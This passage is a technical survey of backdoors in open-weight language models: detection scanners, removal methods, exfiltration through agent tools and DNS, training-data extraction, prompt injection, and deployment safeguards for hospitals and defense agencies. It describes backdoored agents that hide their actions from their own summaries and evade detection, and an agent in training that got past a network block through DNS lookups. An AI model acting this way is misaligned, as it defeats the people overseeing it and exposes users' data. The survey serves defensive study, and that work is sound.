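*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) reports a small test of the scanner's first step. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a villain's quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the backdoor. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered the backdoor.

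This test covered only one backdoor and one step of the scanner, and its sampling was simpler than Microsoft's 510 settings, so the complete scanner might do better. But the second step keeps only text that recurs, so it would discard a single relevant text among 512. The result was probably poor because examples of a topic all use different words, so the model never sees one string thousands of times.

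In a hospital's model, a backdoor that reacts to the name of one clinic has a fixed trigger string that a scan might find. A backdoor that reacts to elderly patients with kidney disease would be more like the Harry Potter backdoor.

### How often an alarm would be right

Thirteen clean models without a false alarm is a good result but a small test. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that n clean models all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

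p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13 this gives 20.6%. Microsoft's result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly accuses one clean model in five.

Suppose a model hub scans 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. This share, 1 in 1,000, is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. It is close to the higher of the two academic estimates for malicious pickle files, and backdoors in the weights are probably rarer. At the measured detection rate of 87%, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. At the upper bound of its false positive rate, it would also flag about 2,056 of the 9,990 clean models, so only about one in 237 flagged models would have a backdoor.

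| False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right if 1 model in 1,000 is bad | If 1 in 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6%, the upper bound from 13 clean models | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% |

Microsoft would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm to lower the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

The upper bound is the highest false-alarm rate the data allow, and the most likely rate could be close to zero. Each alarm also comes with a candidate trigger that a person can type in and judge within minutes. A hospital that scanned five approved models would expect about one false alarm even in the worst case, and could settle it the same day. At that rate, a hub with millions of models would have too many false alarms to settle that quickly.

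If the scanner does not flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 7,000, but only for backdoors like the 47 in Microsoft's test.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

When someone has fine-tuned a model, the defender can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study what is left.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how comparing a model with its original can help detect a backdoor. In less than six minutes, Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, by changing about 5,600 of them (0.0002%). On eight test prompts, the altered model and the original always agreed on the most likely next word. Comparing the altered weights with the originals clearly revealed the changes. A check that looked only at the structure of the altered file flagged one of the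 two changed blocks of weights.

A fine-tuned medical model is a harder case because legitimate training also changes the weights throughout. Tanveer built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and can work with or without an original to compare against. He tried it on 22 files, five of which had backdoors. It labeled four of the five "backdoored", but it labeled the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean files, so the "suspicious" label is useless to a buyer. Tanveer also developed the scanner on these 22 files, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

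Finding the backdoor in a very large model takes a lot of skill, even with the original model for comparison. In a 2026 puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each, and in a practice model with 7 billion. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants searched for the triggers. On the practice model, candidate triggers chosen with a method like that of Microsoft's scanner produced nothing unusual. A probe, which is a simple program trained to recognize signs of deception in a model's internal activity, scored harmless odd strings about as highly as triggers.

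Comparing the practice model with the original worked better. The entrants amplified the difference between the two sets of weights by adding it several times over, and the practice model began reciting a famous mathematical constant in words without being asked. Once they knew the hidden behavior, they ran an automated search and found inputs that triggered it.

The researchers had to rent a cloud server for the large models. One version tended to repeat a certain word endlessly, and they found inputs that caused this. The same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that the original did not have this behavior. They were unsure whether they had found the planted triggers, and were less confident about the other two versions.

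This approach assumes the original is clean. If the developer planted the backdoor, or trained on poisoned text before the first release, there may be no clean copy to compare with.

### Comparing activations with a matched model

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a method that needs a clean model of a similar kind, which does not have to be the suspect model's exact parent. It uses activations, the numbers each layer produces while the model processes a text.

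The defender fine-tunes a public model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect model's on the same prompts. Since these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and measures how far their activations differ. Where they differ most, the suspect is doing something that its normal behavior doesn't explain.

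The method is practical because the difference is also large for prompts that merely come close to the trigger. The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts, written by Claude Opus 4.7, for every suspect model. Each group's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its average difference exceeds the typical one. In the Harry Potter model, the group about the books scored about 6 and a group expressing obsession with some fictional series scored about 2.7, although neither sets off the backdoor. Chance alone would put one or two of the 518 groups above 2.7 but practically none above 6, so the first score would give an auditor a strong clue and the second a weak one.

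The method ranked relevant groups well above chance in all eight backdoored models the team tried, four of its own and four by others. In two of these models, adding a secret string after a request unlocks harmful answers. The method could not reveal the string, because it is random and no prompt can come close to it. But the top-ranked groups contained questions about subjects like bombs and cyberattacks, so the auditor could tell that someone had tampered with the model's refusals.

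The team also examined Alibaba's unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. Political topics that are sensitive in China ranked first of the 518 groups. The signal was weaker in an older DeepSeek model and absent in two Llama 2 models. This fits the political training that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen encountered, but the researchers say the result can't show whether anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

#### What an attacker could do about it

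An attacker who knew the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a public model. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, it worked in only 13% to 48% of triggered cases instead of all of them. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without making the backdoor unreliable.

In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the group about the books fell from first to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. A backdoor that works about half the time and sometimes misfires is less useful to an attacker, but a patient attacker might accept it.

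Every suspect model had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the method's performance on the largest models is unknown. Results also depend on the comparison model. When the researchers used a Llama model to check a Qwen one, the two backdoors they tried still stood out, but few or none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The researchers also added some of the 518 groups themselves, deliberately placing them near the triggers. For a hospital, each check would cost about as much as a short fine-tuning run, plus the time of someone able to interpret the ranking.

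Recovering the full trigger is harder than getting a clue about it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify topic-like triggers in cases where the defender already knew the harmful behavior. Their methods succeeded on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### The Sleeper Agents study

If a repackager's copy turns out to have a backdoor, the hospital should delete it and go back to the developer's original. Backdoor removal is worth considering when no clean original exists, or as a precaution.

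The best-known test of removing a backdoor is Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted the two backdoors that Microsoft later copied, the hostile sentence and the insecure code, and then applied the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to respond to them that way.

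The backdoors survived attempts to remove them and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made the problem worse in one respect by teaching the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. They then behaved better in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Training barely changes the weights when the model already answers well, so training on examples without the trigger leaves the backdoor almost intact. The study covered deliberately planted backdoors in models from 2023. Safety training that happened to include the trigger would presumably have removed them.

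Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor with the original recipe, but their two models also wrote insecure code in about 41% and 70% of cases when the prompt named no year. An ordinary security test would have caught this. They then changed the recipe to hide the backdoor better.

### Removal methods from 2026

#### Cutting out neurons

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) remove a backdoor by switching off the few neurons it depends on, only 0.1% of the total. To find them, they search for tokens that make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, then identify the neurons that respond most to those tokens. Across six models, this reduced the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a backdoor that had worked 60% of the time would work less than 3% of the time. The models kept an average of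 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

The method is built for backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. Its search starts from such requests, so it has no starting point when a backdoor instead makes a model favor one drug in the discharge letters it writes.

#### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

In another approach, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This may also remove the attacker's backdoor if the two rely on some of the same internal mechanisms.

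*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether backdoors share internal mechanisms. It measured how different triggers change a model's activations and compared the directions of the changes, where a score of 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

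They then planted a known backdoor with 200 examples and removed it with 200 more. They report that this greatly reduced the success of unknown backdoors in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models while leaving ordinary performance largely intact. In these experiments, the defender knew that the attacker wanted to get harmful answers but didn't know the trigger. They detected refusals by looking for certain words, which is a rough measure.

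*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026) reports 115 experiments that applied the same idea to agents. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the model to ignore the second backdoor then erased almost all the rest. No original backdoor survived the complete procedure when the defender's trigger was different from the attacker's but of the same general type.

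The agents behaved normally afterwards, but their middle layers still showed signs of recognizing the old trigger. Antoun and colleagues saw a similar separation between detecting a trigger and acting on it in the Gaperon models. The risk is that later fine-tuning could reconnect the two, which would be worth testing.

According to Vaughan's summary, removing one known backdoor also cleared 52 of 60 unknown ones in the same model, but only about 36% when the model held up to four installed together. An attacker who knew about this defense could therefore plant several backdoors to weaken it.

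#### Checking that removal worked

The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A hospital that applies one of these procedures cannot measure success this way. It would end up with a changed model that no longer matches the developer's signature, needs complete retesting, and may never have had a backdoor. For most hospitals, a verified original from a developer they trust is a better choice than a suspect model that has been through a removal procedure.

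### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What the defender needs | What has to be true of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | The trigger is a fixed string that the model memorized, and one of the final checks registers the behavior |
| Comparing weights | A clean copy of the parent model | The planted change stands out from legitimate ones |
| Matched activations | A clean model of a similar kind and a broad set of prompts | The trigger is rare in ordinary text, and some test prompts come close to it in meaning |
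| Safety training, as in Sleeper Agents | Examples of good behavior | The training examples happen to set off the backdoor |
| Cutting out neurons | The model's files, with harmful and harmless prompts | It makes the model obey harmful requests |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | The ability to fine-tune the model | It shares machinery with the defender's, most reliably when the triggers are of the same type |

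A defender can combine these methods, since a backdoor that escapes one may not escape another. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their measure to the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant text ranked second. Even then, they had help from researchers who knew what to look for.

### The 2022 proof about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that no feasible amount of testing can find certain backdoors. The proof covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A bank's program for approving or refusing loans is one example.

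The attacker starts with a normal classifier and adds a component that checks whether minor details of the input form a valid digital signature. In a loan application, the details might be the last digits of several amounts. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the decision. The attacker holds the private key and can adjust almost any application to carry a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

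The proof shows that anyone who could find an input on which the honest and altered classifiers disagree could also forge signatures. Cryptographers believe forging them is infeasible, and model signing relies on the same belief. A tester could therefore submit a billion inputs a second for a century and have practically no chance of finding the backdoor.

This result applies to a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers, like a customer of a hosted model. A hospital with the weights could also look for the added component. A stronger result in the same paper shows that, for some simple networks, even someone with the weights and the training data can't tell the altered model from an unaltered one. In these networks, the developer picks most of the weights at random and trains only the last layer. The attacker picks the random weights from a slightly skewed distribution, and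 detecting the skew would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

Nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models, in which training adjusts all the weights. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning data or fine-tuning. These backdoors often react to partial triggers and leave memorized text behind. Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones in its test.

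A more sophisticated attacker could come closer to the theory. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic check into a transformer, the type of network that language models use, so that even a defender with all the weights could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor. The defender might still notice the unusual circuit in the weights, without learning what it does.

Theoretical results are more favorable to removing backdoors than to detecting them. In a later paper, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that for some simple kinds of model, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their proof is far from covering language models, so the 115 experiments on agents are better evidence of what removal can do in practice.

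## How a compromised model can do harm on a private network, and how to limit it

Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own server, and the model has a backdoor that no scanner detected. The weights can't open a connection, read a file or send an email. Unless the serving program has a flaw, the backdoor can do harm only if something or someone outside the model acts on its output. That could be a tool that carries out the model's requests, a doctor who trusts its answer, or someone who questions the model after the hospital has trained it on patient records. Outsiders can also steer a model that has no backdoor by planting instructions in a document it will read. An organization can restrict all of these without knowing whether its model has a backdoor.

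### Theft through an agent's tools

An agent that can read private data and send requests over the internet can steal that data. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights to do this, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each agent had one tool for looking up stored details about the user and another for searching the web. When the trigger appeared, the agent looked up the details and sent them out in a request that resembled an ordinary search. It also answered the user's question. The user data was invented.

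In the medical version, aimed at people who care for Alzheimer's patients, the trigger was one to five ordinary words that a caregiver might well type and that staff in a memory clinic would type every day. Across all models and subjects, the backdoor worked on more than 94% of requests containing the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3% of general questions, and the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

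Two common filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not prevent the theft. In this setup they checked the search results, but the stolen data was in the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei recommend letting the agent contact only approved sites, flagging requests that contain long unreadable strings or stored user details, and requiring separate approval before one task can both read private data and use the network. They have not tested these measures. Each has a drawback. For example, an agent with a short list of approved sites can't answer questions that need the rest of the web.

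#### Watching the requests instead of the replies

Staff who supervise an agent usually read its summary of what it did, but a backdoored agent can leave harmful actions out of that summary. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, almost always alongside the legitimate action, and none of their replies mentioned it in the main tests. When shown the same upload, the original clean model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning had taught the backdoored agents to leave it out.

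A person could approve each action before it runs, but Pallakonda and colleagues point out that users tend to switch to automatic approval after a run of correct results. They built a monitor that checks every requested action instead. A small, fast classifier screens each one and passes the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the action. They tried it on 10,007 commands:

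| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 milliseconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 milliseconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 milliseconds |
| With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 milliseconds |

The 100% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because every malicious command was the same upload in a different conversation. The false-alarm rates are more informative because the legitimate commands varied widely. At a rate of 1.73%, a hospital agent that took 20,000 actions a week would set off about 350 false alarms a week, if its actions resembled those in the test. The judge with the fewest false alarms is a hosted model, so using it would send parts of the conversation to an outside company.

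### Why a firewall also has to control name lookups

Before a computer connects to a named machine, it requests that machine's numerical address from a DNS resolver, a kind of directory service. A resolver that doesn't have the address passes the request on until it reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The owner therefore learns which name was requested, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. Malicious software can hide data in the names it requests.

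In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Haryati and Zychlinski of the security company JFrog showed that a compromised model can leak a password through DNS lookups. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B in about three hours on one Apple computer. Whenever the agent had a tool for running commands, the adapter's backdoor activated in the first exchange of a conversation and sent out a test password. The researchers put the agent behind a firewall that blocked everything except DNS lookups and tested six tool-call formats. The password still got out in five of the six.

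Standing instructions not to run commands made no difference in any of the 20 trials. Without the command tool, the model did nothing unusual, so a hospital that tested it only as a chatbot would have found it harmless.

The researchers then replaced the resolver with one that resolves only approved domain names. The agent still tried to send the password, but nothing left the network, and the resolver logged the refused lookups. An alert on such refusals would give the organization early warning of a compromised model.

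A model can get around network restrictions without an attacker's involvement. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was blocked from the internet but found that DNS lookups still worked and used them to consult an outside chatbot. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, OpenAI responded with blocks at two separate layers and a list of approved domain names.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have recommended "protective DNS" since 2021. Such a service refuses to look up domains known or suspected to be malicious. It is cheap and worth having, but an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on any list. Allowing lookups of only approved names is stricter, and it is practical for a model server because the server needs few names. A machine that drafts letters may need only the addresses of a few internal systems,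 so its resolver can refuse everything else with almost no inconvenience. This is much harder for a programming agent that installs packages and reads documentation online, because it would need local copies of both.

### Getting fine-tuning records back out of a model

A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own letters can expose the records in them, even if no data leaves the hospital during training. Whoever prepared the base model may have designed it to memorize the data it is later trained on. The attacker can then recover the records from the finished model, either by reading its weights or by asking it questions.

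#### Records stored in the weights

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a few neurons in published models so that the neurons would stay inactive for almost any input. When a training example did activate one, the training step wrote a copy of that example into the neuron's weights and shut the neuron off, so further training could not overwrite the copy. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and from BERT, an older text model, including some nearly perfect copies of sentences.

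Hospitals often build small text classifiers by fine-tuning models like BERT, so this attack is relevant to the specialized models that did well on narrow tasks in Lausanne and Taiwan. The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, which an administrator or an intruder could copy. If a hospital published its classifier for others to use, anyone could get the weights.

An attacker who can only query the model learns less. Feng and Tramèr recovered an entire training image this way, but only from a very small model. They could also tell with certainty whether a particular example was in the training data. That alone could be a serious breach if the model was trained on an HIV clinic's records, since a patient's presence in the data reveals the diagnosis.

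In another 2024 paper, *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues tested a similar way of identifying training examples. They suggest that developers publish checksums as a partial defense. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), their attack also works after quantization and after the common methods of fine-tuning only a small part of a model.

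#### Records recovered by asking

The results for modern chat models are more worrying. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained four models with 3 to 32 billion weights to repeat inputs from their training data when given a secret instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would, and when they gave the instruction again, the models repeated data from those examples.

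In the best case, the researchers recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 inputs word for word, or 94.9% if the attacker knew how the inputs began. If the model drafted discharge letters from doctors' notes, these rates would expose about 3,800 or 4,700 of 5,000 notes. The rates may be lower for real notes, because the test inputs were general and financial questions, most of them far shorter than a clinical note, and the model has more chances to make a mistake in a long text. However, a partly correct note with a name and a diagnosis would be enough to harm a patient.

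Larger models leaked more, and training the backdoored models for longer on the new data made the leak worse. The backdoored models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

A simple partial defense is to train the model to predict only the answers, since fine-tuning software often trains it to predict the user's input as well. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the best of ten attempts to recover an input matched 14.3% of the text, down from 63.5%. The hospital should lose little by doing the same, since it wants the model to write letters, not notes. The letters also contain patient details, however, and this defense doesn't protect them. The researchers did not try to recover answers.

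Differential privacy gives stronger protection by adding noise during training, so that no single example has much influence on the model. In a test with mathematics problems, it nearly eliminated the leak, but it also cut the model's accuracy from an already low 14% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and hospitals could not use a model after such a loss.

Removing names from the data first reduces the harm but isn't reliable. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) cites a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. The paper's attack uses code supplied with the model, which is another reason to refuse such code.

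Limiting access also helps, because the extraction takes many attempts. Zhang and colleagues generated 15,000 answers to recover about 40% of the inputs from a model with 7 billion weights. A limit of 200 answers a day per account would stretch this to 75 days, long enough for someone to notice. A hospital should therefore give access to a model trained on patient records only to staff who may see those records, and should never use it for a chatbot on its public website. The hospital can also skip fine-tuning and let an ordinary model look up the records it needs, though that model will be less adapted to the hospital's style.

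### Wrong answers and unsafe code

An air gap does not protect users from bad answers, because they still receive the model's output. A backdoored model could leave an allergy out of a medical letter or remove a login check from a program. Most published tests of such backdoors use code, since software can score it automatically. Much less is known about how reliably an attacker could plant bad clinical advice.

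In its 2024 recommendations for generative AI, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advised organizations to check all generated code and limit its use in critical modules. Checking the code uses up much of the time the model saves developers. It helps to let scanners find common flaws while people concentrate on who is allowed to do what in the program, which scanners are bad at judging.

A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can have an ordinary program fill in the riskiest details, copying the medication list, doses and allergies from the patient's record. The model then writes only the account of the patient's stay and cannot change a dose in that list, though it could still describe the treatment wrongly in its account. Someone has to connect the program to the record system, and the letter may read less smoothly.

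A model's answers can also leak data from the network. If the chat page displays images from the internet, a compromised model can put patient details in an image address, and the doctor's browser will send them out when it loads the image. This request would not pass through the firewall around the model server. The page should show answers as plain text, without outside images or clickable links, though this makes it slightly less convenient for staff.

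### Instructions planted by outsiders

Prompt injection can work even on a model that nobody has tampered with. An outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the outside material as one run of text, so it may obey both.

Migdal (2025), in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, argues that local models are especially easy to trick in this way. He asked gpt-oss-20b to write a program with a hidden security hole, which he presented as a harmless surprise. The model complied in 95 of 100 attempts with the most effective wording and in 86% of 800 attempts with other wordings. In a second test, he put a string of distracting questions before a request for code that would run an outside program on the developer's own machine. This worked in 43.5% of attempts.

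The comparison with hosted models rests on only a few spot checks, in which the first trick failed against OpenAI's GPT-5 but the second sometimes worked. Migdal also put the malicious request directly into the prompt, so his figures measure how often the model obeys such a request once it is there, not how often an attacker could get it there.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran a broader comparison that tested DeepSeek's models as agents on simulated tasks. NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The full evaluation used three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic for comparison, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CADE's *US evaluation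 finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes how the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked credentials in the simulations.

A ratio of 12 could come from many rates of obeying the planted instructions, such as 2% for the American models and 24% for DeepSeek's. The models tested were from 2025, and open-weight models released since then may do better or worse.

Hosted models are vulnerable to hijacking too. In early 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent based on Anthropic's hosted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers added malicious tasks, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and these often succeeded, according to NIST. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated each attack. An attacker can also make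 repeated attempts, for example by mailing a hospital 20 letters that contain malicious instructions.

The evidence suggests that model quality matters more than where the model runs. Running a model locally increases the risk because organizations often choose smaller models to fit their hardware and don't get the provider's monitoring. It helps if the server has no outbound connections, because it then can't send stolen files to the attacker, but an injected instruction could still change the contents of a letter.

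Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection entirely, because language models don't separate instructions from data. It advises designing systems so that a successful injection does little damage. An agent reading outside material should therefore have only the permissions that the material's author would have. For example, a hospital could remove the model's tools while it summarizes a referral letter from another clinic, so that staff would have to start any follow-up action themselves.

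### What logs miss

In April 2024, the NSA and partner agencies from five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organizations that run outside developers' AI systems on their own premises. It advises them to inspect a downloaded model in a separate secure area before running it in the main network. It also recommends keeping the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, allowing only approved connections through the firewall, and logging inputs, outputs and errors, with automatic alerts.

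Logs often record the wrong things. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a test in which the security company Mitiga published an add-on for coding agents, disguised as a testing tool. Once installed, it copied a developer's entire project to an outside server and left the audit log empty. The paper argues that even a full record of actions is not enough unless the organization has defined which files the add-on should read and where it may send data. The organization also has to update these rules as its work changes, and collect logs from the file system and the network rather than from the agent, whose own account may be incomplete.

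### A hospital assistant that drafts discharge letters

Take a hospital that produces 1,000 letters a week. A doctor opens a patient's record and asks for a draft. The assistant has permission to:

- read that patient's notes, test results and referral letters, and no other records
- save a draft in a separate folder
- use the hospital's internal network, but make no outbound connections or outside name lookups

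The doctor corrects and signs each letter, but a triggered backdoor could still put a false statement in a draft, leave out a warning or favor a manufacturer's drug. It could also encode a few details from the notes in the wording of the letter, which goes to the patient and the family doctor, though this would help only an attacker who could obtain the letters. It could not collect records in bulk. A malicious referral letter could cause the same harm.

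| Change | What a triggered backdoor could do then | What the hospital gains |
|---|---|---|
| Allow web access | Send out the record of every patient whose letter it drafts, up to 1,000 a week | Current drug guidance in the drafts |
| Give the assistant its own account with access to all records | Search for particular people, such as politicians, and put their details into other patients' letters | Answers about a patient's relatives or similar cases |
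| Let it write to the record | Delete an allergy or change a diagnosis, which could affect treatment for years | A few clicks saved per letter |
| Send letters without review | Get its false statements to patients and family doctors without any check | The doctor's reading time |

Web access and access to all records are much more dangerous together than separately, because a backdoored assistant with both could look up any patient and send out their records. A hospital that wants current drug guidance without giving the assistant web access can keep a local copy of the drug database and update it every week, though the assistant would sometimes be a few days out of date.

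Review takes the most staff time, about 33 hours a week if doctors spend two minutes checking each draft against the record. The program can shorten this by showing the source next to each statement. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, because a missing warning leaves nothing on the page to check. A simple program that lists every allergy and new prescription missing from the letter would catch some of them.

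### A coding agent on an air-gapped defense network

An agency developing software for military radios might use an open-weight model as a coding agent on a network with no outside connection. The agent can read the project's code, edit a separate copy, and run tests in a container that is wiped afterwards. Two engineers review each change before it enters the main version.

The air gap protects the code and any classified documents that the agent can read, but the finished software leaves the network when the agency installs it in radios. A backdoor in the model could make the agent insert a flaw for an enemy to exploit in the field, or hide a password in the program. Like AISLE's Linux kernel backdoor, it may need no special trigger word, because the ordinary vocabulary of a radio project could activate it.

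An intelligence agency faces an additional problem if its AI agents read foreign documents, because an opponent may have written them and included instructions for the agents. The agency can have a model without tools summarize the documents, and give only the summary to the agent that writes code. This weakens an injected instruction but may not remove it, and the coding agent loses any details that the summary leaves out.

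| Change | What a triggered backdoor could do then | What the agency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Open a connection for downloading code libraries, with ordinary name lookups | Send out credentials and pieces of classified code | Libraries without the delay of importing them by hand |
| Let the agent write to the main version and the build system | Alter the tests that should catch its flaws, or add a flaw after the review | Faster releases |
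| Reduce the review to one engineer, who also wrote the request | Get a subtle flaw past someone who mainly checks that the request was met | About half the review time |
| Remove the tool for running commands | Write flawed code, but not run anything itself | Less damage, at the cost of an agent that can't test its own work |

Removing the command tool would be safest, but the agent would lose most of its advantage over a chatbot. A better compromise is to run its commands in a container that has no network access, credentials or access to other projects, and that is wiped after use. The agent can still test its work, and wiping the container removes most of what a backdoor could leave behind for later, but engineers have to import every library the tests need.

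Migdal recommends scanning generated code for dangerous patterns and having a second, simpler model check it. The second model should come from a different developer, so that one compromised supplier can't control both. This checking takes little beyond computing power, but it will raise false alarms and may miss a flaw that looks like a design choice. The two engineers therefore remain the main safeguard, and they can read only a limited amount of code in a day. If the agent writes more than they can read, the agency has to slow it down or accept unread code in the radios. It would be sensible to have people write the code for encryption and access control.
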